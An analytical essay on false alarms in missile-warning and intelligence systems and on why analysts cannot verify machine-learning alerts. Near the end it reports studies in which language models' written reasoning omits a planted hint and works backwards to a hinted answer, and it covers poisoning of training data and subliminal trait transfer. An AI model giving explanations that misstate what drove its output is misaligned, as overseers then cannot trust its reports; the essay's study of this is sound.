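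An earlier alarm, on 3 October 1979, left even less time. At four in the morning, the Pentagon told Odom that a radar had detected a submarine-launched missile off Oregon. The object was part of an old rocket falling out of orbit. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes him wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

The GAO lists five Threat Assessment Conferences between October 1979 and June 1980, although Brown's account of 6 June mentions only a lower-level conference. These are five of the six that Barrett and colleagues count. Test data or a faulty computer set off three of the five, so an estimate of how often two sensors are wrong together should leave out at least three of the six.

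### Petrov and the Soviet alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer in a bunker south of Moscow reported the launch of an American missile, then four more. The Soviet warning satellites viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle so that a rocket's exhaust would stand out against dark space. That night the Sun, a satellite and some high clouds lined up in a way the designers had not allowed for, and the software mistook reflected sunlight for exhaust.

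The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had very little independent evidence. Staff who watched the satellite's pictures directly saw no rocket exhaust, but the light made the pictures hard to interpret. Ground radars could have given much better evidence, but a missile from the United States would not have risen above their horizon for roughly another ten minutes. According to the journalist David Hoffman, who interviewed him, Petrov reported a false alarm after about five minutes. Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that he was certain the alarm was false only when 23 minutes had passed and nothing had happened.

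He gave two main reasons for his decision. He expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, and he knew the system was new and still had faults. Neither reason was proof, and by his own account he was far from sure. He made the decision less than four weeks after Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner, in a year that American officials later judged unusually dangerous. A secret 1990 presidential review concluded that the United States might have put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger", according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015).

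Petrov's refusal to endorse a false alert is better established than the popular claim that he prevented a nuclear war. That claim assumes his superiors would have ordered a launch if he had called the alarm real. He had no authority to launch anything, and more senior officers would have had to consider his report alongside other evidence. In 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations stated that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would have decided to use nuclear weapons based on a single source, and that radars and other systems would have had to confirm the attack. Russia has an interest in making its system look safe, and it has not released records that would settle the question.

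### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995, scientists in northern Norway launched a large rocket to study the northern lights. A Russian radar detected and tracked it correctly. Its speed and early path looked to the operators like those of a missile from an American submarine in the Norwegian Sea, perhaps one meant to explode at high altitude and blind Russia's radars before a larger attack. Such a missile could have reached Moscow in about 12 minutes.

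Norway had told the Russian foreign ministry about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crew. Satellites could do little to help Russian officers identify the rocket, because they mainly watched missile fields in the United States.

The officers checked the warning by continuing to follow the track, which led north, away from Russia. By then the alert had reached President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase, the portable equipment a Russian president would use to authorise a launch. Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used it for the first time.

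Some Western specialists regard this incident as the closest a false alarm has come to causing a nuclear launch. Sceptics point out that Russia was not in a crisis with the United States, and some suspect Yeltsin of dramatising the event to distract from the war in Chechnya. As with the 1983 alarm, the public evidence cannot show what the leadership would have done if the rocket had continued towards Russia.

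### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the first weeks of the Iraq war, crews of the US Patriot air-defence system acted on two false classifications before anyone corrected them. On 23 March 2003, a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot.

The Patriot's software classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and the battery's own radar seemed to be the target. The British accident report blamed classification rules that were too broad for the threats present in Iraq. The aircraft had also failed to answer the battery's identification signal, probably because of an equipment fault. In the April shootdown, the system reported the Navy jet as a ballistic missile.

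The crew that fired on the Tornado had about one minute to decide. It might have checked with its battalion headquarters, which had a wider picture of the aircraft in the area, but the equipment for communicating with headquarters had not yet arrived from the United States. The crew followed its rules for self-defence and fired. British investigators concluded that if the crew had waited a little longer, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft when it changed course. But if the object had been a missile, waiting could have killed the crew.

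The missing identification signal was weak evidence of an enemy. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reported in 2005 that the identification equipment performed poorly. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew 41,000 missions, while Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to 1. If one friendly aircraft in ten failed to send the signal and enemy missiles never sent it, a missing signal would raise the odds of an enemy missile tenfold, but only from about 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 400.

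In 1979, the absence of launch detections from the satellites was convincing evidence that there was no attack, because officers knew the satellites were working. The Tornado's failure to return an identification signal was much weaker evidence that it was hostile, because the identification equipment often failed. The Defense Science Board also criticised the largely automatic operating procedure and training that encouraged crews to trust the software, both of which make automation bias more likely.

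### The 2026 report about a Chinese ship

The most recent case concerned a suspected shipment, not a missile or an attack expected within minutes. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported it for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. In the spring, during the war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

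Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* summarizes CNN's findings in detail. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

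Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely at the report. They found that it had come from a chatbot and that the chatbot's identification was wrong. The operation did not go ahead.

The standard format probably helped the error to spread. Officers are used to assuming that whoever wrote such a report has weighed the sources. Here the chatbot had supplied the central claim, and the format gave no sign of that. NORAD's line tests caused a similar problem in 1980, when a message took the form of an attack warning although there was no attack. But the officers in 1980 could see on the same board that no sensor supported the numbers. A reader of the intelligence report would have had to ask for the manifest and the intercepts and check whether either mentioned nuclear components.

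Officials probably had more time to check than in the missile alarms, because a cargo ship travels slowly. They could presumably have examined the sources before the aircraft took off. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports one likely reason for the late check. Intelligence experts told CNN that the US government has no single standard for verifying information from AI tools, and that agencies use different ones.

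The account should be treated with caution because it comes from four unnamed people. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) relied on CNN's report, so they do not independently confirm it. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific special operations command, where the original intelligence came from, answered CNN's questions, and the Hindustan Times knew of no official statement when it published.

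The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's opinion, and nobody can know how China would have responded to a boarding. It is also unclear how much of the error to blame on AI, since the United States made a similar one in 1993, long before chatbots. It wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying chemical-weapons ingredients to Iran, and an inspection found none. The AI may have contributed in 2026 by letting one analyst produce a plausible finding and a professional-looking report with little review from others.

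### Which checks worked

| False warning | What exposed the error | What the check needed |
|---|---|---|
| NORAD, November 1979 | Satellites and radars had detected nothing | Data that bypassed the faulty display |
| NORAD, 3 June 1980 | No sensor supported the totals | Sensor signals displayed beside the totals |
| Soviet Union, 1983 | Petrov doubted the alert, and no missiles arrived | Knowledge of the system's faults and of likely attack plans |
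| Russia, 1995 | The rocket's path led away from Russia | Several minutes of further tracking |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Nothing, until after the crew had fired | A link to headquarters, or more time |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Officials examined the basis of the report | Access to the sources and a reason to look |

People could check a warning most conclusively against a second source, provided that its data took a separate route and they knew it was working. In 1995 and 2003, the second source was missing or unreliable. In 1983, its data would have arrived too late for the first decision, but in time to prevent a Soviet launch if commanders had waited for it.

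Context is a less reliable check because it can make a true alert look false. Petrov rightly doubted the alert because he expected a larger attack, but the lieutenant at Pearl Harbor wrongly dismissed one because he expected American bombers. Petrov would have been wrong too if the United States had planned to begin with a few missiles aimed at Soviet leaders. Context is most useful for suggesting what to check next. In 1995, for example, a Russian officer could have asked whether any neighbour had announced a launch.

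Forces can sometimes gain time to check a warning by taking steps they can reverse, as Strategic Air Command did. But the other side may detect those steps. After the June 1980 alarms, reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and put their own on alert in response. A US defence official could not assure them that this wouldn't happen.

Knowing how a system fails helped most when the error looked strange. A sudden jump from 2 missiles to 200, on one screen but not another, suggests a broken computer even to someone who has never seen that fault. But a chatbot's mistake about a ship's cargo reads like any other well-written sentence, so a reader who knows that chatbots make such mistakes still has to check whether this is one.

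## Why an analyst may be unable to check an algorithm's alert

Suppose a machine-learning model monitors a base for mobile missiles. One night it flags a launch as likely at any moment, based on three faint changes: a vehicle park is slightly warmer than usual, the rhythm of radio traffic has changed, and a few trucks are moving on a road that is normally empty at that hour. The analyst on duty checks her display, which uses the same sensors, and sees ordinary activity.

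To check an algorithm's alert, an analyst needs evidence that does not depend on the model, but she may not be able to get it. The model may use patterns that people do not perceive, or data she is not cleared to see. Her other evidence may have passed through the same sensors or software. The signs may be spread over too many sources to review, or she may run out of time. Warning centres do not publish how often these problems occur, so what is known about them comes mostly from laboratory research, medicine and the writing of a few officials.

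### Patterns people do not perceive

Training adjusts a model to use anything in the data that helps it predict the answer, whether or not a person would notice it. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* gives two medical examples. Models can use a photograph of the retina to estimate a patient's blood pressure and smoking status, and a knee X-ray to estimate how much pain a patient feels.

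Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave the best-known account of such patterns. They were studying images that someone has altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a model misclassify them. They defined a feature f as any number a model can calculate from an image x. If y is +1 for images that belong to a class and −1 for the rest, the feature is useful when

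average of y × f(x) > 0

The feature is useful but "non-robust" if a tiny change δ to each image, chosen by an opponent, can reverse the connection:

average of the lowest possible y × f(x + δ) < 0

To test whether such features predict anything by themselves, Ilyas and colleagues took small photographs in ten classes and altered each one slightly until a trained model assigned it to a different, randomly chosen class. They then labelled it with that class, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new model on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It classified 63.3 per cent correctly, compared with 95.3 per cent after normal training and 10 per cent for guessing.

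A little of the visible information might have leaked into the new labels. A second version of the experiment addressed this by giving every class the label of one particular other class, so that the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The model still classified 43.7 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly, so the tiny alterations must have carried real information about the classes.

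*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests two reasons why people miss these features. Human eyesight may not be sharp enough, or the mind may be unable to grasp fine patterns spread across a whole image. In the missile example, the model might have learned a faint relationship between the temperatures of hundreds of pixels. The analyst could look at every one of them and still not know what to check.

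### What later research changed

Later research also found that these non-robust features can predict well, but it casts doubt on how far anyone should rely on them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried the features with other ways of training a model, such as having it fill in hidden parts of an image. In the worst case, non-robust features gave 31 per cent of the accuracy that ordinary images gave, compared with 79 per cent for robust features. Li and colleagues therefore called the non-robust features shortcuts that suit one method of learning. But a warning model that relies on a shortcut can still raise true alerts while the shortcut works.

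In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) trained some models normally and others in a way that discourages the use of non-robust features. To measure the effect of changed conditions, they tested both kinds of model on familiar images and on images degraded by blurring, noise and similar changes. The table gives the accuracy for two of their five image collections.

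| Images | Normal training, familiar images | Robust training, familiar images | Normal training, degraded images | Robust training, degraded images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue samples | 88.6% | 76.1% | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| Eye scans | 82.9% | 72.6% | 27.7% | 60.9% |

The normally trained models did better on familiar images and much worse on degraded ones. The images were very small and the damage was artificial, so these figures do not apply directly to satellite images. But they suggest that a model's advantage over people could disappear when there is smoke, bad weather or a new kind of crisis, which is when a warning centre most needs it.

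A pattern can also be robust but hard for people to see. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) found that models could identify patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, which radiologists generally believe is impossible. On X-rays from other hospitals, the models scored 0.91 to 0.99, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They still did better than guessing on blurred or noisy images. None of the explanations tested, including body mass, disease and breast density, came close to accounting for the result, and the researchers never found the feature responsible. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (Duffy, Clarke and colleagues, 2022) attributed part of models' demographic predictions from heart ultrasound videos to confounders, which are other characteristics that accompany the one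 of interest. A warning model might likewise respond to something that usually accompanies a launch, such as a senior officer's visit, and raise an alert at every visit.

Some strange classifications are faults in a single model. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) separated these faults from real patterns by comparing a model with others trained in the same way from different random starting points. For images altered to fool only one of the models, slight rotations, crops and colour changes restored the correct answer about 86 per cent of the time. Ordinary adversarial images kept their false label through the same changes about 95 per cent of the time. Engineers could use a similar test on a warning model. An alert that vanishes after a trivial change to the input is suspect, though one that survives may still come from a confounder. *Adversarial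 Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) finds no consensus on the mechanism behind adversarial examples and favours a different explanation, in which a network packs in more features than it has room to keep apart.

Researchers also disagree about how well people can see the patterns. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often anticipate the label a machine will give to an adversarial image. But *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement fell almost to chance once the experimenters controlled for clues such as colour and the choice of answers. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) found that subtle changes to an image can influence people too. But the influence on people's choices was small, and an analyst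 would need to see far more in the data to confirm an alert.

Training may help analysts with some patterns. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), four chess grandmasters studied positions illustrating ideas that researchers had extracted from the chess program AlphaZero, and all four then improved. Analysts could train in a similar way in peacetime. Chess is a favourable case, though, because a strong program can supply any number of examples and show which move was best.

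### Data the analyst is not cleared to see

Intelligence agencies divide secret information into compartments, and even a person with a high clearance may lack access to a particular one. If the model can search more compartments than the analyst, it may base an alert on a source she cannot examine. In the missile example, the evidence of a change in radio traffic might come from a secret interception programme that she does not know exists.

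In *Intelligence in a Data-Driven Age*, Weinbaum and Shanahan (2018) wanted algorithms to reach data in every compartment, because officers had to combine by hand whatever the algorithms could not reach. Cortney Weinbaum was a management scientist at RAND, and John Shanahan was the Air Force general who led Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to analyse drone video with machine learning. They foresaw that data-protection rules might then give algorithms access to fields that analysts were not cleared to see. Agencies would have to decide how far to trust the algorithms and how to audit their work. The article does not describe a system that already worked this way.

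Hidden sources can also make an analyst count the same evidence twice. Suppose the odds of a launch are 1 to 1,000, and she reads a report of an intercepted message that is ten times as likely to appear if a launch is coming as if it isn't. That raises the odds to 1 to 100. If the model then raises an alert based on the same message, and she treats it as new evidence of equal strength, she will put the odds at 1 to 10 and, without access to the alert's source, cannot discover the mistake.

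A warning centre can reduce this problem by always having someone on duty with access to all the data the model uses. It can also attach a short description to each alert, giving the type of source and its past reliability without revealing the secret information. The Kabul team avoided the problem by giving Raven Sentry only unclassified data.

### Evidence from the same sensors or software

An analyst may have plenty of other evidence that is no use for checking an alert because it depends on the same processing step as the alert. For example, infrared sensors change with age, so software corrects their readings. If a faulty correction makes a cold vehicle park look warm, both the model and the analyst's display will use the wrong temperature. The analyst may then see the warm patch on her screen and take it as confirmation of the alert.

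An analyst can just as easily dismiss a correct alert because her display looks ordinary. The display may hide weak readings to stay legible, while the model uses them all. An ordinary-looking display then shows only that no single reading was strong enough to appear, which is consistent with an alert based on many weak readings. In 1979, the fact that satellites and radars detected nothing was much stronger evidence against an attack, because they would almost certainly have detected one.

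Adding a second algorithm to check the first may not help much either. Ilyas and colleagues explained that models trained separately on similar data tend to learn similar features, which is why an image altered to fool one model often fools others. Two models trained on the same recordings of missile launches could therefore make the same mistake.

An analyst can't tell whether a report independently confirms an alert without knowing which sensors, software and training data the two share. A warning centre can set up a separate route for sensor data before a crisis, like the one Strategic Air Command had in 1980, but an analyst can hardly set one up during an alert.

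### Signs spread over too many sources

Many weak signs can together make a strong case, even when none of them seems worth reporting. Suppose a model monitors 200 sources, such as fuel deliveries, ship positions and cancelled leave. Each one shows a change that is 1.05 times as likely before an attack as at other times. If the changes are independent, their combined likelihood ratio is

1.05²⁰⁰ ≈ 17,000

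An analyst would need ten hours to review all 200 sources at three minutes each. If she has time to read only ten sources, they will raise her estimate of the odds of an attack by a factor of about 1.6, and she may reasonably wonder why the model raised an alert.

The model may also be badly wrong about the combined ratio. If the 200 changes are 20 independent clues, each appearing in ten places, the ratio is 1.05²⁰, or about 2.7. An analyst who reads a few sources can check whether their data are accurate, but usually can't tell how many of the 200 changes repeat one another, as news reports copied from a single agency do.

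Supporters of data fusion want to find these scattered signs. *Artificial Intelligence Analysis Applications* (Frierson and Arias, 2019), a primer for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, quotes Letitia Long, a former director of the US agency for satellite imagery, who said that some targets are too faint for any one kind of intelligence to discover. The National Interest's *The Data-Driven Transformation of Intelligence* claims that Russian forces left a digital trail before they seized Crimea in 2014, but that American agencies, distracted by a large Russian exercise, missed it. The relevant traces are much easier to pick out in hindsight, however.

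Weinbaum and Shanahan wrote that collecting large amounts of data may leave people with more than they can search, yet too little that they can access and use to validate a finding.

### Too little time

Some checks are possible but take longer than the time available to decide. In the earlier example of a missile with a ten-minute flight, the commander had 120 seconds. A colleague with the right clearance might need five minutes to find the source, and reviewing the 200 sources would take all night. Only a check prepared beforehand, such as a radar already pointing the right way, can be finished in two minutes.

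Weinbaum and Shanahan expected the time available for decisions to shrink further. They wrote that machine learning could weigh options and start an action within milliseconds. It might respond to indications and warnings before operators had time to read an alert, or act within limits that people had approved in advance. They presented this speed mainly as an advantage over a slower enemy, and asked whether minutes of decision time might come to seem "luxurious relics of the past". In the same article, they called the repercussions of unexplained machine decisions in national security "unknown, untested".

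If a response begins before anyone has read the alert, no one can verify that alert first, however clear the evidence. People can then check only the system and the limits they set for it. This may be acceptable for blocking a suspicious network connection, which an operator can restore a minute later, but it is much harder to accept for firing a weapon.

### When the model and the display disagree

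Return to the missile base, with some invented numbers. On average there is a launch in one hour out of 1,000, usually a test. Each of the three faint signs is ten times as common just before a launch as at other times. The display marks a sign as unusual only if it is at least 20 times as common, so it marks none of them. If the signs are independent, the odds of a launch are

1/1,000 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 1

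or 50 per cent. But if one routine convoy caused the heat, the radio traffic and the movement, the three signs together count as one. The odds are then 1 to 100, and the chance of a launch is about 1 per cent. The analyst's screen looks the same in both cases, so the disagreement between her display and the model does not tell her which is right.

Records of past disagreements would help more. Suppose the base has ten launches in 10,000 hours, or about 14 months, and, for simplicity, that the display never gives a false sign of a launch. The model flags nine of the launches, and the display shows something unusual before six of those nine. The model also raises 27 false alarms while the display looks ordinary. It has then raised 30 alerts that the display did not support, and three of them were right. A share this low would suggest that the faint signs often have a common cause.

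| Rule for an alert the display does not support | Launches caught, out of ten | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Always overrule the model | 6 | 0 |
| Always accept the alert | 9 | 27 |
| Ask another sensor, which supports two of the three true alerts and one of the 27 false ones | 8 | 1 |

If analysts overrule every alert they cannot confirm on the display, they catch the same six launches they would have caught without the model, because the model helps only when it detects launches they cannot see there. If they accept every unconfirmed alert, they catch those additional launches but also get 27 false alarms. Using the alerts to direct another sensor works much better than either approach, provided that the sensor is independent and there is time to use it.

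*Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split between two image-recognition models, one trained in the ordinary way and the other trained to be less sensitive to non-robust features. Among 50,000 photographs, exactly one of the two models was right on 7,142. The ordinary model was right on 5,002 of these, or 70 per cent, and the robust model on the other 2,140. On these 7,142 photographs, a person who always rejected the less visible cues would usually have made the wrong choice, though always trusting them would still have led to 2,140 errors. The 70 per cent comes from comparing two models and does not measure how often a model would beat a trained analyst.

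Checking a slightly altered version of the picture does not settle whether an alert is right either. Cropping 2 per cent from the edges of the photographs removed about a third of the cases in which only the robust model was right, but it created a similar number of new ones, so the total hardly changed.

### How an enemy can exploit the gap

An enemy can try to make an attack look harmless or a harmless event look like an attack. Decoys, such as dummy missiles, work on people as well as machines, and an analyst who suspects one can ask for a closer picture. False signals that only the model responds to are harder to deal with, because the analyst does not know what to examine. Her display would look the same whether the faint signs at the missile base were real or planted.

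Models can make such mistakes even when no enemy causes them. Frierson and Arias describe an algorithm that, during testing, greatly overestimated the number of missile batteries in North Korea because burial sites there can look like batteries from above. The example came from Joseph Bermudez, an imagery analyst who knew about the burial sites. A country could create similar confusion deliberately, and the primer raises the possibility of "AI camouflage" that deceives software but not necessarily a human analyst.

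Laboratory models can be extremely vulnerable to deliberate changes in an image. Tiny alterations by Mouton and colleagues reduced the accuracy of their normally trained models to 0.04 per cent or less. Their robustly trained models kept between 57 and 74 per cent, though the earlier table shows how much accuracy that training took away on familiar images. These attacks altered the digital image directly. A foreign army would usually have to change how real objects appear to a distant sensor it does not control, which is much harder. There seems to be no public case of a state deceiving another's missile-warning model in this way.

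The enemy may also corrupt the data from which a model learns. Lievisse Adriaanse (2024), in *Hiring a Hackable Colleague*, distinguishes this threat to automated intelligence work from the deception of a finished model. Bad training data could teach the model to treat real preparations for an attack as normal, or to react to a meaningless pattern. The model might still pass every ordinary test, because none would contain that pattern. The danger is greatest where a model learns from news reports, social media or commercial data, which outsiders can influence.

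People may not find the corruption by reading the data. In experiments on "subliminal learning", researchers instructed one language model to be obsessed with cats and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes acquired the obsession, although the data never mentioned cats. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a way of retraining a model by adjusting only a small set of added numbers. Whether anything similar could happen in a missile-warning model is unknown.

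Weinbaum and Shanahan wanted analysts to learn to recognise manipulated data. Such training would help with a forged document, but not with changes that humans cannot perceive. A second sensor that relies on different physics is a better defence against those changes, because the enemy would have to make both sensors give consistent false readings.

### Whether a track record can replace checking

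A person can trust a thermometer without understanding how it works if its readings have always been right, and supporters of machine learning can argue that a warning model should earn trust in the same way. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) gives the philosophical basis for this argument, reliabilism. On this view, a person knows something if they hold a true belief that comes from a reliable process, even if they cannot explain why the process is reliable.

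This is a good argument when there are many outcomes and conditions stay much the same, as with Israel's predictions of where rockets will land. If an officer had to recheck each prediction by hand, the warnings would come later and probably be less accurate.

The difficulty is deciding which part of the model's track record applies to the alert. In the missile-base example, the model made 28 mistakes in 10,000 hours, counting the launch it missed, so it was right 99.7 per cent of the time. Yet it was wrong in 27 of the 30 alerts that the display did not support. An analyst facing such an alert needs the second record, which covers only 30 cases. With three correct alerts out of 30, the true share of correct alerts of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 27 per cent.

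The conditions under which a model earned its record matter as much as the numbers in it. The normally trained models for eye scans did well on familiar images, but that record did not show how badly they would do on degraded ones. A warning model's record comes mostly from peacetime, and the limits of testing and distribution shift are most severe for the surprise attack it is meant to detect. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* acknowledges a related weakness in reliabilism, that its supporters know little about how cognitive processes work. The inner workings of a machine-learning model are similarly obscure, which makes it hard to tell whether a process that was reliable yesterday is still the same process today.

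An enemy can make matters worse by behaving normally while the model builds up its record. Frierson and Arias explain that a government has to hide the details of its algorithms so that an enemy cannot manipulate them, but this secrecy also prevents outside experts from examining the record.

A track record can justify acting on an unchecked alert when the record covers the same kind of alert in similar conditions and a mistake would be reversible. Sounding a siren in a city under frequent rocket fire meets both conditions. No such record exists for nuclear attack. Warning centres could improve the evidence by running a new model without acting on its alerts, and by counting separately the cases where it disagreed with the analysts.

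### Whether operators have always relied on processed signals

A second reply is that this problem is not new, and alerts can indeed be impossible to check without any machine learning. Radar operators have always seen their equipment's output, not the radio waves themselves. The officers at NORAD in 1979 read totals from software they could not examine, and the Patriot crew in 2003 had about a minute to question a wrong classification.

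But older processing usually gave the operator a narrower result. A radar track shows an object's position and direction, and the operator or analyst then judges what it means. When a model combines heat, radio traffic and truck movements into an alert of a probable launch, the alert already includes much of that judgement, which Grabo left to analysts.

Written rules are also easier to investigate and correct after a failure. British investigators could identify the Patriot rules that were too broad, and engineers can change a rule without retraining the system. The advantage is limited, because nobody could reproduce the exact failure of 1979, and knowing the rules would not have given the Patriot crew more time.

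Past false alarms give little reason to trust processed signals without checking them. Officers identified the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 as false by using sensor data that had bypassed the faulty equipment. If a warning centre replaced those separate readings with one combined score, its officers would lose that evidence, even if the score were more accurate on ordinary days.

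## Whether an explanation from the system solves the problem

Even an accurate explanation of an alert only describes the model, but the analyst needs to find out whether someone is about to launch a missile. Explanation methods report which inputs, past cases or reasons lie behind a model's output. They are an obvious remedy when an analyst cannot check an alert herself, and the Defense Innovation Unit already asks bidders for software that shows its reasoning.

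### Scores for each input

The most common kind of explanation gives each input a share of the credit for the alert score. Many methods use the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. Here the members are the inputs and the winnings are the score. The credit for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

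where n is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is the number of inputs in that set, and v(S) is the model's score when it has only those inputs. The sum covers every possible S. In effect, the formula adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages the change in the score when i is added.

Suppose a missile-warning model has two inputs, heat and a track. Its score is 0.05 with neither input, 0.30 with heat alone, 0.25 with the track alone and 0.90 with both.

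| Order | Change when heat is added | Change when the track is added |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, then track | 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25 | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 |
| Track, then heat | 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65 | 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20 |
| Average (the credit) | 0.45 | 0.40 |

The two credits and the starting score of 0.05 add up to 0.90, but the credits are easy to misread. The model gives 0.25 with the track alone, but an analyst who discovers that the heat was only sunlight might subtract its credit of 0.45 from 0.90 and expect a score of 0.45. The results differ because 0.40 of the score appears only when both inputs are present, and the formula splits that amount equally between them.

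The credits show what moved the score, but not whether the heat came from a missile. If sunlight on a cloud produced the same readings, heat and track would receive the same credits, and the explanation would be accurate even though the alarm was false. The credits also do not show whether the inputs are independent. Software builds an infrared track from the same hot spots that it reports as heat, so both credits may depend on one satellite.

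A model with 200 inputs has 2²⁰⁰ possible sets of inputs, more than 10⁶⁰, so software has to estimate the credits, as the widely used method SHAP does. The model also needs a number for heat even when it runs "without heat". Developers must choose that number, such as zero or the average reading for the area, and the credits change with the choice.

### Whether a saliency map reflects the model

For images, the equivalent of a list of credits is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most influenced the output. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on the model at all. They replaced a trained network's learned numbers with random ones, layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. A map that explains what the network has learned should change completely.

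When the researchers randomised parts of the network, maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed. Maps from GradCAM changed, as did simple gradient maps, which show how much a small change in each pixel would alter the output. With two other methods, the outline of a bird was still visible after several parts had been randomised, although the maps no longer matched on which pixels counted for or against the answer.

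In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted sensible-looking parts of a handwritten digit. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced similar pictures. An analyst might therefore see a neat outline around a missile launcher and wrongly assume that the model had recognised it.

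Later research found that this result does not always hold. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome depends on the images and the task. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed a modified test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that maps from a version of SHAP changed when the network was randomised. Researchers still use the test on new models. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), a newer image model's maps changed greatly when it was randomised, which its developers took as evidence that the maps highlighted the regions the model used.

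The test rules out maps that ignore the model, and maps that pass can help engineers find faults. If a warning model's map highlights the border of the image instead of the hot spot, something is wrong. But a map that highlights the hot spot doesn't help the analyst identify it.

### Similar past cases

An explanation can also show the analyst the past recordings that most resemble the new one. This suits how experts often work. *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a guide from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, describes research on how firefighters, surgeons and racing drivers make decisions under pressure. They recognise a situation as similar to one they have met before and imagine how the same response would turn out. An analyst who has seen many forest fires might notice at once that a supposed launch flickers like one.

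The method's reliability depends on the collection of cases. If launches make up a larger share of the collection than of real events, the closest matches will make a launch look too likely, the same base-rate problem that affects confidence scores. The display should therefore show how often each kind of event occurs, as well as the closest matches.

Past cases help least when an attack is a surprise. In 1973, a search for earlier troop concentrations beside the Suez Canal would have returned years of Egyptian exercises, all of which ended peacefully. The software also needs a measure of similarity. If it compares images by features that people cannot perceive, the analyst may see five images with no obvious connection to the one on her screen.

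### Written reasons from a language model

A language model can explain an alert in ordinary sentences, which are easier to read than a column of credits. Many models also write a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the output.

To test whether a model's explanations are faithful, researchers add a hint such as "the answer is C" to a question and check whether the model mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. In one case, a model given a trigonometry problem and the hint "the answer is 4" worked backwards and produced an intermediate value of 0.8 so that the calculation would end at 4. Similarly, a warning model whose instructions mentioned that commanders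 expected an attack might raise an alert because of that remark but cite heat and radio traffic in its explanation.

Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not apply to current models. The rate also varies between studies. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a rate below 20 per cent for reasoning models, though it adds that they are more faithful than models not trained to reason.

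*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. On easier questions, a model may settle on an answer early and then keep producing reasons for it. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) also links faithfulness to the difficulty of the task and the model's training. These findings suggest that a warning system's written calculation of a missile's path deserves more trust than its short justification of a label such as "hostile". If a separate language model writes up a sensor model's alert, this reason for trust doesn't apply, because the text played no part in producing the alert.

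*Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more consistent, describes a practical way to check an explanation by changing the factor cited as decisive and seeing whether the answer changes as it should. In the two-input example, removing the track lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.30, so the claim that the track was decisive would pass. If the score stayed at 0.90, the claim would be false. A warning centre could run this check automatically within seconds.

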